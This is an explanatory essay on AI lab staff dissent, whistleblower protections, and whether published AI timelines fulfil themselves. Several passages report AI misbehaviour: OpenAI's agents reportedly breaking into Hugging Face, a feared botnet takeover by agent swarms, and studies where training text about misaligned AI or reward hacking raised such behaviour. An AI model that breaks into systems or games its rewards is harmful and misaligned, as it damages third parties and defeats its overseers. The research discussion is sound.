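In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The signers objected that broad confidentiality terms kept them from speaking publicly about dangers they saw. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and the risks the signers feared were not illegal. They asked companies to stop punishing criticism about risks and to set up a way to report risks anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts. Six of the 13 withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

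### Two colleagues on how hard alignment is

Leike moved to Anthropic, where his colleague Evan Hubinger argued in a November 2025 post that alignment remained a hard, unsolved problem. In January 2026 Leike wrote that it was not solved but increasingly looked solvable. Both statements can be true. The two men differ in how hopeful they are, but a reader would need to know how likely each thinks a solution is to tell by how much.

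Neither employee has contradicted the company. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* describes three scenarios for how hard alignment might be without committing to one, so employees can lean toward different scenarios and still be consistent with it. If Anthropic had announced that it would solve alignment by 2027, Hubinger would have had to word his views more carefully to avoid contradicting it.

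Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, went further in September 2026 when he replied to a colleague who had resigned. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). He also said that "we do not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence, and that the company was not clearly on course to solve the problem.

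Hubinger presented the probability as his own view, writing "I personally think", but he wrote that "we" lack a plan. Someone in his job is probably an operative member on that question, so readers can give the second statement more weight as evidence about the company. Stanciuc stated it more strongly than Hubinger did, dropping the word "clearly" and writing that Anthropic "is not on a path to finding one".

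### Resignations in 2026

Jacob Coxon, who trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), a version of an Associated Press report. Its headline refers to what he saw in three years at "the lab", but he spent those years at both companies. He had been at Anthropic for four months, as Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports, and left two months before his first shares would have vested.

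Giving up the shares is good evidence that Coxon was sincere, though not that he was right, and it makes it hard to believe that he was advertising his employer's product. He accused Anthropic of less than the headlines suggest. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors, but feared what it would do as the pressure grew. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* article, adds that he found Anthropic's safety work genuine but thought no company could build such systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

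Coxon also wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by" 2030, and that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press but express fear in private. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* quotes both remarks. If he is right, official statements understate what the leaders think. But he named nobody and gave no numbers, and "could" is consistent with a 1% chance or a 50% one. Fortune reported that he was describing "some" people working on AI, which is all his evidence can support.

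Another Anthropic safety researcher, Mrinank Sharma, had left earlier in the year to write poetry, warning that the world was in peril. He meant a set of connected crises, of which AI was only one, so his departure doesn't show how hard he thought alignment was.

Dismissals are even harder to interpret. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, not because of her objections. She denies the accusation. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and the firing may make other employees more cautious either way.

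### A letter that the companies endorsed

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signers write that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" and that this could outpace people's ability to understand or control the results (text reproduced in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing such work.

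The AI workers who signed did not yet ask anyone to slow down, as Nolan (2026) makes clear in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Nolan quotes a policy expert who had talked to many signers and said they did not want a pause. However, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story published by 6abc, reported that they had urged the government to slow development.

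Signing was probably not an act of dissent. Dario Amodei signed, and so did OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief research officer, who help set their companies' positions. Anthropic then announced that it supported the petition. OpenAI wrote that it believed the world might one day need to pace AI development, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said much the same on a podcast. The request was also addressed to the government and required nothing of the signers' employers. Signing may have been a bigger step for staff at Google or Meta, which thezvi does not list among the endorsers.

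Earlier in the year, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees had put more pressure on their own companies by signing "We Will Not Be Divided", a letter asking the companies to resist the US military's demands for looser limits on its use of AI. Both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept terms that Anthropic had refused, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The signers were asking their employers to turn down something the employers seemed to want, which is much closer to dissent.

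Leike, Hubinger and Coxon all signed the July statement. Some signers went beyond its text, and their views differed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people had to coordinate a slowdown in order to survive. His colleague Dean Ball did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response. A signature therefore shows that the signer supports the request, but very little about how dangerous they think AI is.

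An endorsed letter can still make later dissent easier. An employee who had assumed that her colleagues were untroubled could now see their names on the letter. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, thought the letter was mainly valuable for building shared awareness that coordination was needed. Anthropic or OpenAI would also find it awkward to rebuke an employee for saying that AI development may need to slow down, now that the company has said so itself.

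### Who speaks and who stays silent

thezvi reproduces a count of the signatures on the evening of July 28, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signers | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind and other Google signers | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares don't measure how many staff agreed with the letter. The nine in ten at Anthropic who did not sign may have disagreed with it, thought it too weak, considered it none of their business or never seen it. thezvi thinks the organizers concentrated on senior people. Anthropic's higher share might mean its staff are more worried, or only that signing is easier when the chief executive has signed too.

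Even so, many signers were cautious. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list, lists 267 anonymous signatures out of 1,134, or 24%. Some of these signers may have feared their managers, but others may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers online. Only 70 people left a public comment, so the opinions reporters quoted came from about 6% of the signers.

The number of public critics doesn't show how many employees privately disagree. Suppose 300 of a laboratory's 1,000 employees doubt the date it has adopted as a working assumption, and each has a 2% chance of saying so in public. On average, six will speak. If 600 doubt it but each is half as likely to speak because the company has just fired a critic, the average is still six. The other doubters may keep quiet out of loyalty or fear, and outsiders can't distinguish them from colleagues who agree with the date.

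An anonymous survey would be much better evidence, but no leading laboratory seems to have published one about its staff's views on timelines or catastrophic risk. The response rate would matter a great deal. If 40% of the staff replied and half of them thought the date too early, the share among all staff could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, depending on the views of those who didn't reply.

Individual testimony is most useful for facts the speaker could observe. Leike knew whether his team got the computing power it asked for, and Hubinger presumably knows whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning superintelligence, but neither has special knowledge of what will happen by 2036.

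### Legal protection for staff who report risks

California's SB 53 also protects some employees who report dangers. They can report a serious danger even if the company has broken no law, which in effect addresses one complaint of the "Right to Warn" signers. The act prohibits contracts that would prevent such a report and requires the largest developers to give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway.

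A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover more people. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, but it was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

| | SB 53 (in force) | Federal bill (pending) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies |
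| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | A security weakness, a violation of federal AI-related law, or a failure to respond properly to a specific danger |
| Belief required | Reasonable cause to believe it | Reasonable belief |

Neither text would clearly have covered Coxon's posts. SB 53 probably would not have applied to him, because he trained models instead of assessing their risks. It also covers reports to the authorities or to people inside the company, and he addressed the public. He described a general danger from racing and did not allege a specific failure. The OpenAI executive's concerns about children would probably not have counted as a catastrophic risk under SB 53 either.

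These rules also do not help an employee who merely thinks that a published date is wrong. A laboratory that expects to solve alignment in four years may be heading for trouble if its staff expect it to take ten, but disagreeing with a forecast is not in itself reporting a specific danger. Whether she can safely voice her disagreement depends mostly on her employer.

The federal bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new session begins in January 2027. Grassley's party will then be in the minority, since Democrats won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The bill has supporters in both parties, so its sponsors could reintroduce it. Another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would move frontier safety rules such as California's to the federal level, according to the office of one of the lawmakers behind it, cited in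 *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If it passes, employees in California will need to check whether Congress has kept their current protections.

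## Whether published timelines change what happens

A laboratory's published timeline can change how long the work takes, because investors, rivals and governments read it and act on it. An employee who thinks the published date is too early may therefore be right when it appears and wrong a year later. Social scientists have studied this problem for about a century, mostly using banks, prices and elections. There is less evidence about AI. People cite dates in company documents as reasons to spend money, but the documents seldom show whether those people would have spent it anyway.

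### Forecasts that come true because people believe them

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) tells a story about a sound bank that fails in 1932 because depositors hear a rumor that it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money. He defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false view of a situation that leads people to act in ways that make it true. The people who spread the rumor can later cite the failure as proof that they were right all along, which Merton calls a "reign of error".

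The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that correct economic forecasts are impossible because people react to them. If a forecaster adjusts the forecast to allow for the reaction, people will react to the adjusted forecast, and so on forever. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a public forecast can be correct even when people react to it. Herbert Simon reached the same result for election forecasts that year.

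Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give a simple version of the proof. It uses a square with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge that stays inside the square must touch the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome. The proof therefore needs outcomes that stay within limits and do not jump as the forecast changes.

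Suppose that AI of a given level would arrive in 6 years if nobody announced a timeline. Suppose also that announcing a timeline of *a* years draws in capital, so that the AI arrives in 4 + 0.2*a* years instead.

| Announced date | Actual arrival | Compared with no announcement | Was the forecast right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 4.6 years | 1.4 years sooner | No, AI arrives 1.6 years late |
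| 5 years | 5 years | 1 year sooner | Yes |
| 6 years | 5.2 years | 0.8 years sooner | No, AI arrives 0.8 years early |
| 10 years | 6 years | No change | No, AI arrives 4 years early |

Only 5 solves the equation *a* = 4 + 0.2*a*. A forecast of 5 years is self-fulfilling in Merton's sense, because it would have been false if nobody had published it. Announcing 3 years changes the arrival date more, but that forecast doesn't come true, and critics would probably call it a failed prediction that made no difference. The forecast of 6 years is correct as long as the forecaster keeps it private.

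A forecaster who starts from 6 and keeps correcting for the public's reaction gets 5.2, then 5.04, then 5.008, approaching 5. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), Grunberg and Modigliani complained that the philosopher Roger Buck had misunderstood this procedure. They meant that the forecaster can do the arithmetic first and publish only the answer, rather than publish one wrong forecast after another until she catches up with the public.

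But she can do that only if she knows the formula, and no laboratory knows its own even roughly. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that knowing the formula includes knowing how far people will believe her. If the announcement draws in half as much capital as she expected, AI arrives in 5 + 0.1*a* years, and the correct forecast is about 5.6 years instead of 5.

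The formula also depends on how forecasts influence people. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models the outcome as moving partway toward the announced forecast. If AI development responded to forecasts this way, an honest forecast of 6 years would remain correct after publication, and only a dishonest one would shift the date.

Sometimes no published forecast can be correct. Suppose that if the forecast is 5 years or less, the government restricts AI training so severely that AI takes 9 years to arrive. If the forecast is longer, the government does nothing and AI arrives in 4 years. Every possible forecast is then wrong once it is published. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies.

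Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that forecasters can cope with such jumps if they can pick forecasts at random and need only be right on average. Over many cases like the invented one, a forecaster could announce 5 years a fifth of the time and 5 years and a day the rest of the time. AI would arrive after 5 years on average, but each forecast would be off by at least a year. Perdomo warns that forecasts can pass this kind of test and still be useless.

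### Moore's law as a schedule

Moore's law is the best-known case of a technology forecast that became a target. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year, and predicted that this would continue for another decade. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. By the 1990s the American chip industry was publishing a roadmap, later an international one, with target dates for each new generation of smaller components.

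A chipmaker can't produce finer patterns until other companies have the right machines, chemicals and design software ready. A supplier that finishes two years early has spent its money too soon, and one that finishes two years late loses its customers. A shared schedule helps all of them, whether or not anyone would have predicted those dates on their own.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued in *Knowing Machines* (1996) that technological trends last partly because technologists believe they will last and invest accordingly. Harro van Lente and Arie Rip described in 1998 how such an expectation turns into a requirement. Once a company expects its rivals to keep up with the trend, its managers treat the forecast as the minimum they have to achieve.

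The industry sometimes went faster than its roadmap. The 1994 edition scheduled chips with 180-nanometer features for 2001, and the 1997 edition moved them up to 1999. If companies sped up to beat a date they expected their rivals to meet, the roadmap's own influence made it wrong, as with the announcement of 6 years in the invented example.

The rival explanation is that the trend had technical causes. Smaller transistors cost less each, and for decades they were also faster, so companies had good reason to shrink them without any prediction to follow. Moore found the pattern in data from before 1965, when nobody was aiming at it. Solar panels became steadily cheaper for decades without a comparable schedule. When the physics became harder, having a target did not keep Intel on schedule. It planned a new generation of chips for about 2016 but did not ship them in volume until 2019.

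Both explanations are probably partly right, with physics limiting the possible pace and the roadmap helping hundreds of companies get closer to that limit. Nobody can say how much the roadmap contributed, because there was no second chip industry without one. The roadmap also broke each goal down into technical problems that particular suppliers could work on, whereas an AI laboratory's goal of "an automated AI researcher by March 2028" doesn't specify what to build next.

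### How AI dates enter other people's plans

Data centers take years to plan and build, so an AI company has to order chips and electricity before it knows whether its research will succeed. When OpenAI announced its research goals with target dates in October 2025, it also described about $1.4 trillion in commitments to computing infrastructure, which Altman said might have to grow if the research succeeded. The company's expectations influenced its spending plans, but publishing them may have had no effect, since OpenAI could have ordered the same chips and kept the dates secret.

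Publishing a timeline matters only if it changes what someone else does, and investors are the obvious candidates. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that before its share sale Anthropic was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. A forecast that large can attract capital without a date, and the published extracts from Anthropic's prospectus gave none. Some buyers of the shares may have remembered the company's earlier forecast, but nobody has shown that it affected the price they paid.

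Stock prices can react to a statement within hours. On November 30, 2026, Amodei published an essay that mentioned, among much else, that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during trading that day as the passage drew attention. Anthropic's own shares rose by about 7% that morning, according to the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. But MSCI was adding Anthropic to its stock indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares, so the rise may have had little to do with the essay.

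Statements also affect hiring. OpenAI's announcement of its four-year alignment goal was partly a job advertisement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This evidence concerns safety practices rather than dates, and thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that some candidates may name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

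A date seems most likely to be self-fulfilling when rivals are setting their schedules. In one of Merton's examples, two nations are convinced that war between them is inevitable, and each arms itself in response to the other's "defensive" moves until they have the war they expected. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", and shows that in a group of trackers, a forecast can come true simply because everyone believes it. If laboratories behave this way, each might hurry to meet a date that none of them thought realistic at first.

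Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and thezvi argues that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence induces others to race, but neither is talking mainly about published dates. A rival learns far more from a new model it can test than from a forecast about 2027, so products may drive the race even if everyone ignores the forecasts.

Governments hear these dates as arguments for acting quickly. In its March 2025 submission, Anthropic used its expected dates to argue for more electrical power and tighter export controls. The US government's AI Action Plan that July favored faster construction of data centers and power plants and better enforcement of export controls. But President Trump had already declared an energy emergency in January, so the overlap is weak evidence that the forecast persuaded anyone. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political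 institutions to Tolkien's slow-talking tree, Treebeard, and bases his argument on the speed of progress instead of a date.

### Influence or a good guess

If a laboratory announces that AI will take 5 years and it does, the announcement may have made AI arrive a year sooner, as in the invented example. It is also possible that AI would have taken 5 years anyway and the laboratory guessed correctly. Perdomo makes the general point that the data alone may not show whether a forecaster influenced events or only predicted them.

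A correlation between announced dates and spending doesn't show that the announcements affect spending. Executives who see strong results inside their company have reason both to announce an early date and to buy more chips, so early dates and higher spending would occur together even if nobody outside read the announcement.

Internal records would be better evidence. If a company's board minutes showed that it brought an order forward because a rival had announced a 2028 timeline, that would be evidence of influence, particularly if an earlier draft of the budget had a later delivery date. Investors' memos could show whether a published date changed their estimates or was only cited to support a decision they had already made.

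A mistake could also provide a natural experiment. Suppose the publisher of a widely quoted forecast corrected an arithmetic error and moved its date from 2028 to 2033, in a week with no other news about AI. Investors would then cut their spending plans if they had been relying on the forecast, but not if they had other reasons for spending. Researchers could run a smaller experiment by giving fund managers the same description of a laboratory with one of two forecast dates, chosen at random, and asking how much they would invest.

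### Warnings that aim to be wrong

In a footnote, Merton mentioned the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy, a "suicidal prophecy" that changes people's behavior so much that it fails to come true. People who issue warnings usually hope their predictions will fail in this way.

In September, Amodei (2026) published such a warning in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also feared a repeat of the attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

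Amodei asked companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, without halting training. He proposed that they give independent evaluators access like that of employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek whatever agreement they can with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

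His period of 6 to 12 months runs from March to September 2027. If no such botnet has appeared by then, Amodei can credit the precautions, and his critics can say there was never any danger. To choose between these explanations, investigators would need to know whether models could carry out such an attack in controlled tests, and whether safeguards introduced after the warning had stopped real attempts.

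The replies show that the essay had some influence. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Altman agreed with Amodei the same day and promised that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators too. Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also expressed support. But Altman also said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks, and the company had already paused some training, so the essay probably affected what OpenAI promised in public more than what its leaders thought about the pace of AI.

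Others questioned the motives behind the warning. The investor David Sacks said the companies could slow down without new regulation. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, described the largest companies as a cartel asking for permission to set everyone else's terms. Karpf thinks Amodei believes what he wrote but was "not worried enough to delay going public". These objections matter to whether Amodei's proposals are fair, but his warning could be correct even if it is self-interested.

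Governments may respond to a warning about AI by speeding up its development. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI. For someone who sees AI development as a race, a warning that AI is close to becoming dangerously powerful is a reason to speed up. But Trump's government later backed a voluntary accord that, as Amodei notes, recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators.

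In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The company had moved dozens of technical staff to work on safety and related problems, and was moving more than 100 others. After finishing any model that advanced the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable. He asked lawmakers to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days.

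In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a model from the AI Futures Project to estimate how much time these measures would gain.

| Measure | Estimated delay (median) |
|---|---|
| Six-week postponement of pretraining | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, if kept up throughout | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
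| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months for AI research, 3.5 to 5 months for nearly all white-collar work |

The first figure is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the postponement, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. All the estimates are very uncertain, but if they are roughly right, the warning has so far changed the arrival of dangerous AI by days or weeks, and a larger effect depends on legislation.

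Tech Trenches objects that no outsider can verify the postponement, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. The delay is probably real, since the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But the delay isn't evidence that the warning persuaded anyone. Amodei wrote the essay and runs the company, so both the warning and the delay may reflect what he already believed.

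### What a statement can change about alignment

Merton contrasted his example of a bank run with Halley's comet, whose orbit doesn't depend on anyone's predictions. Similarly, published timelines mostly don't affect how difficult alignment is, but they can change how many people work on it and how long they have.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that solving alignment takes 1,000 researcher-years and 100 people are working on it, so they need ten years. If a laboratory announces that the problem can be solved in four years, and this attracts 150 more researchers, they will finish in four. If the problem actually takes 5,000 researcher-years, the same announcement shortens the work from 50 years to 20, which is still far longer than the forecast. If progress depends on experiments with systems that don't exist yet, the extra researchers may make little difference. An optimistic date could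 even do harm if funders conclude that the problem is nearly solved and fund something else.

Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time for alignment. Lifland and his colleagues think it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. Pacing could give researchers either amount of time, but who is right depends on how hard alignment is.

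Talking about AI might affect alignment more directly, because language models learn from large collections of text that include forecasts, news and fiction about AI systems that deceive or attack people. A model might learn from this text that AIs behave this way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on different amounts of such text. Adding more synthetic documents about misaligned AI notably increased misaligned behavior, while adding more documents about well-behaved AI reduced the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

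Researchers at Anthropic had reported a similar result in January 2025. They trained a model on invented documents that described Claude as prone to reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. The documents discussed this behavior without demonstrating it, but the model still became more likely to behave that way. Further training like that used for commercial models removed the most serious effects.

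Both experiments changed only the training text, so they are good evidence that such text can influence a model. It is less clear how much this influence matters in practice. Tice and colleagues trained models that are tiny by current standards, and they deliberately increased the share of documents on one subject. A test score also doesn't show what a much larger model would do when working for hours with real tools.

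These results are a poor reason to stop discussing the dangers. Developers choose their training data, so they can leave out some documents or add others, and Anthropic is already reviewing its pretraining data as part of its alignment work. The experiments also concerned descriptions of how AI systems behave, not estimates of how hard alignment is, and a bare prediction that alignment will take until 2040 contains no misbehavior for a model to imitate.
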